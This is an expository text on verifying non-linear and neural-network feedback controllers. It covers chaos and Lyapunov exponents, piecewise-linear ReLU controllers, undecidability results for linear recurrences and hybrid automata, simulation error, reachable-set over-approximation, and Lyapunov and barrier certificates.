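Non-linear controllers are hard to verify partly because slightly different operating conditions may produce drastically different trajectories, according to Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*.

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast such differences grow. If δ(t) is the distance at time t between two trajectories that start very close together, the exponent is

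λ = lim (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)),

taken as the initial distance shrinks to zero and the time grows without limit. The distance then grows roughly like e^(λt) for as long as it remains small. (A system has one exponent for each state variable; this is the largest, which nearly every pair of trajectories shows.)

With an exponent of 1 per second, an error of one millionth grows to 1 in ln(1,000,000) seconds, or about 14. A sensor a million times more accurate reduces the initial error to one trillionth, but this extends the forecast by only another 14 seconds. If errors grew in proportion to time instead, the better sensor would make the forecast last a million times longer.

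The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In the example it is 1 second, yet the forecast remains useful for most of the 14 seconds. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions are effectively meaningless, which is too pessimistic for an accurate sensor.

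In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. A positive Lyapunov exponent indicates only the separation, so it is not enough to establish chaos. The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) has an exponent of ln 1.2, or about 0.18 per step, but it is not chaotic because its state grows predictably and without bound.

A crude controller can make the same plant chaotic. Suppose the actuator always pushes at full strength, switching direction as abruptly as a simple thermostat switches on and off. It pushes by −1 when x is zero or more and by +1 when x is negative. A state between 0 and 1 then moves to somewhere between −1 and 0.2, and a state between −1 and 0 moves to somewhere between −0.2 and 1. The gap between two nearby states grows by 20% a step until they are on opposite sides of zero. The controller then pushes them in opposite directions, leaving them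 nearly 2 apart. An initial error of one millionth makes the forecast useless within 76 steps.

The loop is still safe, and the proof takes one line. Every state between −1 and 1 moves to another state between −1 and 1, so if the unsafe states begin at 2, no trajectory that starts in this range can reach them. Chaos rules out long forecasts of individual trajectories, such as where the state will be at step 100, but a safety argument may need only a set of states that trajectories never leave.

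### Measurements on trained controllers

Engineers now often use reinforcement learning to train neural networks to control robots, adjusting the networks by trial and error to earn more reward. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for controllers trained with three such methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on noise-free simulated tasks. They shifted each starting state by 0.0001 and followed the result for 1,000 steps.

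On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, the SAC and TD3 controllers had negative exponents, so nearby trajectories came together. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these tasks and kept moving within a region of high reward. On the harder tasks, with a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah", all three methods produced chaos. In one case, changing the angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different outcome after about 50 steps.

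Dreamer V3's exponent for walking was 0.16. If that is a rate per control step, as the divergence within 50 steps suggests, an error grows a millionfold in about 86 steps. The exponents were zero with no controller acting, but this comparison is of limited value because a walker that takes no action presumably collapses and lies still.

The chaos affected performance as well as prediction. Some controllers with high average rewards did badly from starting states very close to ones where they did well. Young and Pugeault conclude that nobody can guarantee the worst-case performance of a chaotic control system. The on-off loop is an exception because it has a known safe set, but nobody had found such a set for these walkers.

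*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) attributes much of the chaos to the reward. The reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depended only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so training did not control how the rest of the body moved. The proposed remedy is to record 128 runs of the trained controller, pick the one with the highest reward, and train the controller further to follow that run in every variable the controller observes. The results were uneven, as four of the twelve comparisons show.

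| Task and training method | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before, out of 1,000 | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking, SAC | 0.192 | 0.003 | 920 | 940 |
| Walker walking, SAC | 0.066 | 0.005 | 976 | 974 |
| Humanoid walking, PPO | 0.012 | 0.005 | 28 | 4 |
| Walker walking, PPO | 0.046 | 0.053 | 961 | 904 |

If the exponent is again counted per step, an error in the SAC humanoid now takes about 4,000 steps to grow a millionfold, up from 72 and longer than the 1,000-step test. The humanoid also fell less often, which explains its higher reward. The paper reports a roughly tenfold reduction in the exponent for both methods, but its figures for PPO, another common training method, show a reduction of about threefold at best, and one exponent rose slightly. The PPO humanoid had a low exponent from the start but earned hardly any reward, so it was never really walking.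 A low exponent is therefore evidence of good control only if the robot is also doing its task.

All twelve exponents were still positive after the extra training. According to the paper, the method may also work poorly from starting conditions unlike those in the recorded runs, or when important variables are hidden.

### When feedback makes errors shrink

The exponent is a property of the whole loop. According to *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), its measured value depends on the control policy and the damping as well as the dynamics. Feedback can therefore reduce sensitivity as well as cause it, which helps designers. The plant with multiplier 1.2 has an exponent of 0.18 per step on its own. With u = −0.7x and a start within 5, errors eventually halve at each step, so the exponent is −0.69.

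However, the controller has to be fast enough. Stein uses the example of balancing a stick on one's hand. Small errors grow at a rate of √(g/L), where L is the stick's length, so they grow by a factor of 2.7 in about 0.3 seconds for a 1-metre stick and 0.1 seconds for a 10-centimetre one. A person can correct movements of up to about 2 cycles per second, which is fast enough for the long stick but too slow for the short one. Stein calculates that the task becomes much harder below about 45 centimetres.

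A negative exponent describes the long run, so it can also hide a dangerous period in which nearby trajectories move apart. In the loop with the limited actuator, trajectories that start at 4.8 and 4.9 both return to zero, but the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 2.1 over the first 17 steps. A forecast for step 17 would therefore be very sensitive to the starting value.

A contracting system avoids this problem because the distance between any two of its trajectories, measured in a suitable way, shrinks at least exponentially from the start. The effects of its starting state, past sensor errors and past gusts of wind therefore fade. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains controllers for legged robots to produce this property, along with a function that certifies it. Training uses the full state, which a simulator can supply, but the finished controller needs only the robot's own sensors. The paper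 reports that the property held in tests with disturbances absent from training, such as strong wind.

Mathematicians can work out when some loops are certain to contract. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a language model whose output becomes its next input. The model's temperature setting controls how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next words. The paper proves that the loop contracts when the temperature is above a threshold proportional to the network's largest gain, which is the most it can magnify a small change. Below the threshold, contraction is not guaranteed, and for some settings the loop cycles or becomes chaotic. But a single step that magnifies errors is not enough for chaos, which requires a positive exponent, meaning that errors grow on average along the trajectory.

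### Controllers made of linear pieces

Neural networks add a difficulty of their own, which is easiest to see in those built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit's sum crosses zero, the network's output is an affine function of its input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. When a sum crosses zero, a different affine function applies. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into pieces with flat boundaries and is affine within each piece.

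Two such units are enough to reproduce the controller with the limited actuator exactly:

u = 1 − max(0, 0.7x + 1) + max(0, 0.7x − 1).

The controller has three pieces: full push up, u = −0.7x, and full push down. So even the smallest ReLU controllers can have several resting points and a limited region of attraction.

A network with N units has 2^N possible patterns of units that are on and off, but most never occur. Vincent and Schwager trained a 40-unit network to imitate the van der Pol oscillator, a standard non-linear system with two state variables. Of the network's roughly one trillion possible patterns, only 248 occur.

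The number of pieces grows when the network acts repeatedly. Running a loop for T steps is like running one network made of T copies joined end to end, and each copy can divide the pieces left by the one before. How fast the number grows depends on the loop. Over four steps, the limited-actuator loop goes from 3 pieces to 9 with a gain of 0.7, but reaches 49 with a gain of 4, which makes it chaotic. The van der Pol network went from 248 pieces at one step to 33,946 at ten, which is far below the theoretical ceiling of 248^10 but still a lot for a system with two variables. The taxiing aircraft's loop has 93,298 pieces for a single step, and listing them took 44 hours.

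In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018), Xiang, Tran and colleagues compute exactly which actions a ReLU controller can produce from a given set of states by following each of the controller's linear pieces. They then use the result to estimate, one step at a time, which states the loop can reach. The number of pieces makes this impractical over long periods. Controllers built from smooth units, like those of the chaotic walkers of 2024, are also non-linear but have no linear pieces to follow.

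*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes the reachable states more compactly by keeping each unit's on-off choice as a variable instead of listing every combination. For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, the description grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A controller with 40 units needs 400 on-off variables for ten steps. The description is exact, but to check whether it includes an unsafe state, a solver has to search combinations of those 400 choices, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the number of choices.

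## When no formula gives the trajectory

The formula x(t) = 0.8^t x(0) answered every question about the one-line loop. Most non-linear loops have no closed form, meaning a formula that gives the state at any time from a fixed, finite combination of standard functions. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can predict such a loop or prove anything about it, but that doesn't follow. An analyst can ask four separate questions:

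- Does a trajectory exist?
- Does a closed form express it?
- Can a computer approximate it?
- Can an algorithm decide something about all the trajectories, such as whether any of them reaches an unsafe state?

The trajectories of a pendulum with drag have no known closed form, but a computer can approximate them very well. Some linear systems have closed-form trajectories, yet nobody knows a general way to decide whether those trajectories ever reach a given boundary.

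### Trajectories that end early

If time runs in steps and the dynamics give a next state for every state, a trajectory exists because the analyst can keep applying the dynamics. In continuous time, the dynamics give a rate of change, dx/dt = f(x), and proving that a trajectory exists requires a theorem. The usual condition is that f is Lipschitz, which means that its values at any two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem then guarantees exactly one trajectory from each starting state, and that trajectory continues for all time.

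If no single Lipschitz constant L works for all states, a trajectory can end in finite time. For example, dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1 has the closed-form solution x(t) = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one second, so the trajectory does not continue beyond that time.

A switching controller can fail the condition in another way. Suppose the state falls at a rate of 1 when it is zero or more, and rises at a rate of 1 when it is negative. Starting from 1, the state reaches zero after one second. Strictly speaking, the trajectory cannot continue from there, because the state must fall at zero but rise as soon as it is below zero. Mathematicians resolve this by allowing the state to change at any average of the rates on either side of the jump. Here the average can be zero, so the state stays at zero. A real actuator would switch back and forth very fast.

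Even for familiar physics, it can be hard to determine whether a solution exists. The Navier–Stokes equations describe moving liquids and gases, and mathematicians long wondered whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* describes a 2026 proof by an OpenAI model that a flow under an external force can develop a singularity in finite time, which means the solution stops being smooth at some point.

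### The pendulum, with and without drag

A frictionless pendulum of length ℓ swings according to

θ″ = −(g/ℓ) sin θ,

where θ is its angle from the vertical and θ″ its angular acceleration. These dynamics are Lipschitz, so every start has exactly one trajectory, for all time.

For small swings sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and the solution from rest is θ(t) = θ(0) cos(ωt), with ω = √(g/ℓ). A 1-metre pendulum would then take 2.01 seconds to swing out and back, however wide the swing. Released from 90 degrees, it really takes 2.37 seconds, and no combination of powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions gives its angle. Nineteenth-century mathematicians defined a further family, the elliptic functions, which do. With the one written cd, the exact solution is

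θ(t) = 2 arcsin(k cd(ωt, k)), where k = sin(θ(0)/2).

Whether the pendulum's trajectory has a closed form therefore depends on which functions count as standard. A computer has to approximate cd, just as it has to approximate the cosine.

Drag proportional to speed adds a term −cθ′ to the equation, where θ′ is the angular speed and c is a constant. The new equation has no known closed-form solution, even with elliptic functions. But the trajectory still exists and is unique, and a computer can approximate it as closely as needed. Safety can also be easy to prove without a formula. Drag only removes energy, so a pendulum released from rest at 30 degrees never swings past 30 degrees.

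### Formulas that exist and do not help

The logistic map is a one-variable rule,

x(t+1) = rx(t)(1 − x(t)),

where r is a constant and x stays between 0 and 1 as long as r is between 0 and 4. Any number of steps gives a formula, because the analyst can substitute the rule into itself. Two steps from a start at x give

r²x − (r² + r³)x² + 2r³x³ − r³x⁴.

Each further step doubles the degree, so twenty steps, or two seconds of a loop that runs ten times a second, give a polynomial of degree 1,048,576. For r = 4, its largest coefficients have about 800,000 digits and alternate in sign, so rounding errors would make the result meaningless at ordinary computer precision. The polynomial also gives the state only at step 20. Applying the original rule twenty times takes 60 arithmetic operations.

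For a few values of r there is a neat formula that covers every step. With r = 2 it is

x(t) = ½ − ½(1 − 2x(0))^(2^t),

which is as useful as the formula for the one-line loop. Any start strictly between 0 and 1 leads to ½, and from 0.1 the state is within 0.0004 of it after five steps.

With r = 4 the formula looks just as good:

x(t) = sin²(2^t arcsin √x(0)).

The formula comes from writing the state as sin²φ. The next state is then 4 sin²φ cos²φ, which equals sin²(2φ), so each step doubles the angle φ. Each step also doubles any error in the angle, and the map is chaotic. An error of one millionth in the angle makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps. The formula gives the state at step 1,000 directly, but only if the starting state is known to about 300 decimal places, which is far more than any sensor can measure.

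### Does it ever hit zero?

Linear loops always have a closed form, but for some safety questions the closed form is not enough. In a loop x(t+1) = Ax(t) with several state variables and a single reading y(t) = Cx(t), the readings obey a linear recurrence, in which each new term is a fixed combination of the previous few. The number of earlier terms needed, called the order of the recurrence, is at most the number of state variables. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the general closed form as a sum of powers of fixed numbers, each multiplied by a polynomial in t.

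The Skolem Problem is to find an algorithm that decides, given any such recurrence and its first terms, whether a term is ever exactly zero. According to *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026), this is equivalent to deciding whether the state of a linear system ever lands on a given hyperplane, a flat boundary through the origin with one dimension fewer than the state space.

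For example, let y(t+2) = 2y(t+1) − 5y(t), with the first two terms equal to 1. The sequence begins 1, 1, −3, −11, −7, 41, 117, 29, −527 and keeps changing sign, so it might hit zero at some point. Its closed form, 5^(t/2) cos(tφ) with φ about 63.4 degrees, only turns the question into whether some integer multiple of φ is exactly an odd multiple of 90 degrees. Parity gives a simpler way to answer it. Since 2y(t+1) is always even, y(t+2) is odd whenever y(t) is odd. The first two terms are odd, so every term is odd and none is zero.

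Nobody knows how to find such an argument for every recurrence. Computing the terms one by one will reveal a zero if there is one, but it is hard to know when to stop looking. The Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem shows that a recurrence has only finitely many zeros, apart from some repeating patterns that an algorithm can separate out. Shirandami (2026), in *Pseudo-Effectivity in the Skolem-Mahler-Lech Theorem*, explains that the theorem gives no way of finding these zeros and that no general method is known beyond order 4. Bacik (2025) settled the last remaining case at order 4 in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*. The problem is still open at order 5 after nearly a century.

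AI has recently settled other old questions about what algorithms can decide. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems in a single OpenAI release of October 2026. One of the papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. In November, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still described the Skolem Problem as open. For recurrences of order above 4, *Certified p-adic normal forms* (2026), from the same month, lists only results that depend on unproved conjectures. One of these results is an algorithm that works for every recurrence if a strong conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers is true. However, *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026)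 notes that the algorithm is impractical, and that it might give a wrong answer or never finish if the conjecture is false.

Safety usually means staying on one side of a boundary, so checking it means deciding whether the sequence ever goes below zero. This is the Positivity Problem, and it is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem. A sequence y of whole numbers avoids zero exactly when y² − 1 never goes negative, and y² − 1 also obeys a linear recurrence, so an algorithm for Positivity would also solve Skolem. Bacik and colleagues report that Positivity is decidable up to order 5, and that an answer at order 6 would require substantial new results on how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers.

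These difficulties rarely arise with a stable linear loop. If the loop settles at zero and the unsafe states begin at 12, an engineer can calculate a step after which the state stays within 12, then check the earlier steps one by one. The hard cases arise only when there is no margin between the point where the loop settles and the unsafe states, such as when an engineer must determine whether a car that settles at a stop line ever crosses it, even slightly, on the way.

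### A clock, a stopwatch and a computer

For some questions about loops that switch between modes, no general algorithm exists. The standard model of such a loop is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes and some variables that change continuously. Each mode determines how fast the variables change, and other rules determine when the automaton may switch modes and which variables a switch resets. The reachability problem is to decide whether some trajectory from an allowed start ever enters a given mode, such as one that represents a collision.

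Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya, in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), found a sharp boundary between what an algorithm can decide and what it cannot. On the decidable side are initialized rectangular automata, which meet these conditions:

- In each mode, the rate of each variable lies between two constants, whatever the other variables are doing.
- The rules compare single variables with constants, never with each other.
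- A switch either leaves a variable alone or resets it to a value in a constant range.
- Whenever a switch changes a variable's range of rates, it also resets that variable.

For these automata, reachability is decidable and PSPACE-complete. Dropping the last condition for one variable makes it undecidable. Reachability is already undecidable for automata with ordinary clocks, which always run at rate 1, and a single stopwatch, which runs in some modes and holds its value in others.

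This is because such an automaton can simulate a computer. The simplest computer for the purpose is a two-counter machine, a program with two whole-number counters that it can increase by one, decrease by one or test for zero. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts.

One way to build the automaton is to use one clock to mark out rounds of one second and another, x, to store a counter's value n. At the start of each round, x reads 1/2^(n+1), so ½ stands for 0 and ¼ for 1. The automaton resets x to 0 whenever x reaches 1, so x has the same reading at the start of the next round.

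Adding one to the counter means halving this reading. The automaton cannot halve a reading directly, so it resets a spare clock at an arbitrary moment, which gives that clock some reading w at the start of the next round. It then uses the stopwatch to check w. Starting from zero, the stopwatch runs in each of two rounds from the spare clock's reset to the end of the round, which adds w each time. In a third round it runs from the start until x reaches 1, which adds 1 − v, where v is the old reading. The automaton can continue only if the total, 2w + 1 − v, is exactly 1, which requires w to be half of v. If v is 0.25, a trial value of 0.125 passes, while 0.13 gives a total of 1.01 and the trajectory stops.

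To subtract one, the automaton uses the same check with the two clocks exchanged. The counter is zero when its clock reads ½. The automaton can therefore enter the mode that stands for "halt" if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

Switching between modes can be enough to make a loop's behaviour undecidable, even without clocks or rules about when to switch. Quartz, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices*, considered loops with two state variables. Each mode multiplies the state by a fixed matrix of whole numbers, and the modes can follow each other in any order. Their AI-assisted, computer-checked proof shows that no algorithm can decide whether some sequence of modes sends every state to zero. The construction uses 5,799 modes and stores the whole state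 of a two-counter machine in one fraction. Any mode used out of turn puts a factor into the denominator that no later mode can remove.

Alur and Dill proved that reachability is decidable for timed automata, and Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry proved the same for o-minimal automata whose underlying theory is decidable. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved that reachability for systems with piecewise-constant derivatives is decidable in two dimensions but undecidable in three.

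| Class | What it allows | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | Clocks only, which a switch may reset to zero | Yes |
| Initialized rectangular automata | Rates within constant ranges, with a reset whenever a range changes | Yes |
| O-minimal automata with polynomial motion | Curved motion, but every switch resets every variable | Yes |
| Piecewise-constant motion, two variables | A fixed direction and speed in each of finitely many regions | Yes |
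| Piecewise-constant motion, three variables | The same, in three dimensions | No |
| Clocks and one stopwatch | One variable that can pause and keep its reading | No |

Real machines seldom meet the reset conditions. When a car goes from cruising to emergency braking, its acceleration changes suddenly, but its speed carries over and is not reset. Most realistic models therefore fall outside the decidable classes. As with the theorems on planning with hidden variables, this does not rule out proving that a particular car is safe.

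### Time limits, noise and tolerance

One could object that no physical system behaves like the stopwatch automaton. To store the number 50, its clock has to read 1/2^51 of a second, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the check has to distinguish that reading from its neighbours without error. Real clocks are noisy and real journeys end, so perhaps an analyst who allows for both can always get an answer.

Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues proved in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) that a time limit makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative. These include the stopwatch automaton, which needs several seconds for each instruction and so can't finish a long computation before the limit. If rates may be positive or negative, the problem remains undecidable even with a time limit, because some of these automata can fit an unlimited number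 of switches into a bounded time.

When a loop runs in steps and its dynamics are polynomial, limiting the number of steps makes questions about its trajectory decidable, because Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any statement about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. However, the time that known algorithms need can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty steps of the logistic map can be written either as twenty linked equations, each adding a variable, or as one polynomial of degree 1,048,576.

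Noise alone is a less reliable way to make reachability decidable. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), Henzinger and Raskin considered automata that cannot distinguish between sufficiently similar trajectories and found that reachability for rectangular automata remained undecidable.

Allowing a small tolerance works better than requiring an exact answer. Gao, Avigad and Clarke, in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), let the analyst choose a small number δ. Their algorithm returns one of two answers: the system is safe, or changing the conditions by at most δ would make it unsafe. In a borderline case both can be true, and the algorithm may return either. The variables and time must be bounded, but the dynamics can include sines, exponentials and differential equations with no closed form. An engineer gives up very little by accepting the tolerance, since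 she should not rely on a design that a change of one part in a million would make unsafe.

The objection is therefore mostly right. Undecidability applies to exact questions about whole classes of system over unlimited time, and an analyst who only wants to prove that a system stays safe by some margin for twenty seconds can avoid it. She may still not get an answer, because an algorithm that always finishes can take too long to be practical. And a proof for twenty seconds covers a longer drive only if every trajectory ends inside the set of starting states that the proof covers, so that the proof applies again.

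### What a simulation gives instead

Without a formula, engineers usually compute trajectories numerically. The simplest method, due to Euler, treats the rate of change as constant for a short time h, so that x(t+h) is roughly x(t) + h·f(x(t)). It repeats this step until it reaches the time of interest. This approximates one trajectory, with an error at every step.

If the time step is too long, a simulation can be wrong about whether an oscillation grows, shrinks or stays the same size. A 1-metre pendulum without drag should keep swinging equally far, but Euler's method with steps of a hundredth of a second makes a swing of 1 degree grow to about 19 degrees within a minute. The backward Euler method, a common variant that uses the rate at the end of each step, makes oscillations shrink instead. An oscillation of the same frequency that really grows by 4% a second becomes eleven times as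 large in a minute, but with this method and the same step it shrinks by about 40%, so an engineer who relied on the simulation would judge an unstable loop to be stable.

Better methods make such errors much smaller. The error of the classical Runge–Kutta method, which samples the rate four times per step, falls by a factor of about sixteen when the step is halved. Most simulation software also adjusts the step to keep an estimated error below a tolerance. But this estimate is not a bound, and it usually covers only the error made in one step, which the dynamics may magnify later. The output may also miss a violation that begins and ends between two steps.

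For Euler's method there is a proven bound. The error after a time T is at most

(hM/2L)(e^(LT) − 1),

where L is the Lipschitz constant and M bounds the second derivative of the trajectory. If L and M are both 1, steps of a thousandth of a second guarantee an error below 11 after ten seconds, which is useless if the state itself is about that size. Bringing the guarantee down to 0.01 would take steps over a thousand times shorter. The true error is often far smaller than the bound, particularly in a loop where neighbouring trajectories converge, but the analyst has to prove that separately.

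Rounding adds its own error. If each step doubles the state and drops the whole-number part, a start at 0.1 leads to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2, in a cycle that never ends. But in standard double-precision arithmetic, the computed state reaches exactly zero after 55 steps and stays there. Every doubling is exact. The only error is in the starting value, because a binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly and is off by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

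Simulating a chaotic system is still useful. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi showed in 1987 that, for some chaotic maps, a computed trajectory stays close for a long time to a true trajectory with a slightly different starting point. That is accurate enough for an engineer to learn how a loop typically behaves.

Even a simulation with a proven error bound covers only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances. To cover the starting states in between, the analyst needs to know how far apart neighbouring trajectories can drift. With L = 1, the gap between two trajectories can grow by a factor of 22,026 in ten seconds. To guarantee that every trajectory stays within 0.1 of a simulated one over that time, the analyst needs about 110,000 runs for a range of starting states 1 unit wide, and about 12 billion for a square of that width in two variables.

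## Bounding trajectories without solving for them

The main alternative to simulating trajectories one at a time is to move the whole set of starting states forward in time together. A loop's reachable set contains every state the loop can be in at a given time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. The exact set is usually too complicated to describe, so tools compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states at any time, no trajectory can reach one.

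An analyst can also prove a property of the dynamics directly, such as that energy never rises, without computing reachable sets. Both approaches work even when the loop's equations have no closed-form solution.

### One step forward

The one-line loop with a disturbance is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), where each push w is between −1 and 1. If x starts between 9 and 10, then 0.8x is between 7.2 and 8, so the next state is between 6.2 and 9. By the same arithmetic, the state after that is between 3.96 and 8.2. The two endpoints at each step bound infinitely many trajectories, and in this example the interval between them is exactly the set of reachable states.

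A tool can enclose curved dynamics between straight lines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for the sine function with a chord on one side and a tangent on the other. Between 0 and 1 radian, for example, sin x is at least 0.84x and at most 0.88x + 0.04, so the two lines are never more than 0.08 apart. Halving the interval cuts the gap to about a quarter. The same method works for each unit of a neural network, and the tool then combines the lines into bounds on the whole loop.

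In continuous time, the tool also has to cover the moments between steps. Suppose dx/dt = x², x starts between 1 and 1.1, and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. The tool tries the range 1 to 1.3 for the whole step. In that range the rate is between 1 and 1.69, so x rises by 0.1 to 0.169 over the step. The range is valid because x would have to reach 1.3 before leaving it, and x can't rise above 1.269 in that time. At the end of the step, the computed range for x is 1.1 to 1.269, while the exact range is 1.111 to 1.236.

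This check also proves that the trajectories exist throughout the step. No guess passes for a step longer than 0.23 seconds, which is reasonable because the system's trajectories become infinite within a second. When such a check fails, the tool JuliaReach loosens its error bound or shortens the step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) compares JuliaReach with other tools.

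### Lost correlation

An over-approximation of the reachable set can grow quickly even when the set itself shrinks. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the controller is u(t) = −0.5x(t). Substituting gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so states that start between −1 and 1 are within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

Suppose a tool analyses the controller and the plant separately. If x is between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The ranges for x and u are correct, but adding them ignores the correlation between x and u. The sum allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5, even though the controller never pushes up when the state is high. The computed range therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. After ten steps it is about 58 times as wide as it was at the start, while the true range has shrunk about a thousandfold.

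The remedy is to keep u as an expression in x for as long as possible. Suppose the controller is a neural network and the tool can show that its output is always within 0.1 of −0.5x. The next state is then within 0.1 of 0.5x. Starting from the same range, the bound on |x| shrinks towards 0.2. This is slightly loose, but that doesn't matter if the unsafe states begin at 2.

Variables are also correlated across time steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes concrete from symbolic reachability. Concrete reachability reduces each step's result to a plain range for each variable. The symbolic version gives tighter bounds by carrying linear expressions in the starting state and the disturbances across many steps, but it takes more computing. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, therefore runs the concrete version first and uses the symbolic one at the steps where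 the check fails.

### Wrapping

A tool can lose precision even if it computes each step exactly, because it has to store the result as some simple shape. Suppose a loop with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees about zero at every step. An upright square of starting states becomes the same square standing on a corner. If the tool can store only upright boxes, it has to draw a larger square around the tilted one, with sides √2 times as long. This enlargement repeats at every step, so after 20 steps the sides are about 1,000 times their original length, though the true set is still its original size.

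This effect, called wrapping, can make a stable loop look unstable. If each step also shrinks the state by 20%, then after 20 steps the true square is about 1% of its original width, while the box has grown to 12 times its original width.

Splitting the starting square into smaller pieces is of limited help because every piece grows by the same factor. In the undamped loop, keeping each piece's final width to at most a tenth of the original square's would require about 10,000 pieces along each side, or 100 million in all.

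A better shape is the zonotope, which a tool builds by adding up line segments, so that its opposite sides are parallel. A rotation or any other linear map turns one zonotope exactly into another. But each new disturbance adds segments, and the tool occasionally has to merge some of them, which brings back a little wrapping. CLIPPER still reports boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that uses zonotopes, was faster on their problems with turning vehicles. CORA verified a simple car model in 13 seconds, while CLIPPER took 79.

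Non-linear dynamics bend the set as well as turning it, so no simple shape fits it exactly. For a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, Geretti and colleagues report how wide a range each of four tools gave for one variable at the end of the run. The variable started in a range 0.2 wide. JuliaReach gave a final range 0.031 wide, and DynIbex gave one 2.07 wide. If both tools are sound, the true range lies inside both results, so DynIbex's was more than 60 times as wide as the true range.

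### Certificates

A certificate is a function whose checked properties prove stability or safety without computing trajectories. For stability, it is a Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. In steps, with x′ for the state that follows x, a continuous function V has to meet two conditions throughout some region around the target:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
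- V(x′) < V(x) for every state except the target.

The loop then settles from every starting state in a closed and bounded set {V ≤ c} inside the region, because V can only decrease and the state therefore can't leave the set.

For the mode that turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), the function V = x² + 5y² works because after one step it equals 4y², which is less than x² + 5y² unless both variables are zero. Any weight on y² greater than 4 would do. The obvious candidate, V = x² + y², fails because the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0) raises it from 1 to 4.

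For safety, the function is a barrier certificate B, and it has three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every allowed start.
- B > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 under every allowed disturbance.

A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 can never reach a state where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe one.

The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) gives a non-linear example when its actuator can push by at most 1. The controller is u = −0.7x up to that limit, and a wind of up to 0.2 in either direction also acts at every step. The loop starts within 4 of zero, and the unsafe states begin at 5. The function B = |x| − 4 meets the first two conditions. For the third, when x is between 1.43 and 4 the actuator is at its limit, and the next state is at most 1.2 × 4 − 1 + 0.2 = 4. Closer to zero, the controller halves the state before the wind is added, so the next state is within 0.92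 of zero. The same bounds hold for negative states by symmetry. The loop therefore stays safe for ever under any sequence of winds within the 0.2 limit.

Quantities that don't change along a trajectory are easier still. Geretti and colleagues describe a chemical reaction in which the sum of three concentrations should stay constant. Four tools computed reachable sets in 10,000 to 320,000 steps and confined the sum to a range less than 0.00001 wide. The theorem prover KeYmaera X added the three rates of change, which cancel, and proved in 0.2 seconds that the sum stays exactly constant for all time. The proof does not show how the individual concentrations behave.

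### Why certificates are hard to find

Checking the wind example took a few lines, but somebody had to think of |x| − 4 first. Standard algebra produces a Lyapunov function for a linear loop whenever the loop is stable. A stable non-linear loop is also guaranteed to have one under mild conditions, but the proofs construct it from the trajectories, which the analyst was trying to avoid solving for.

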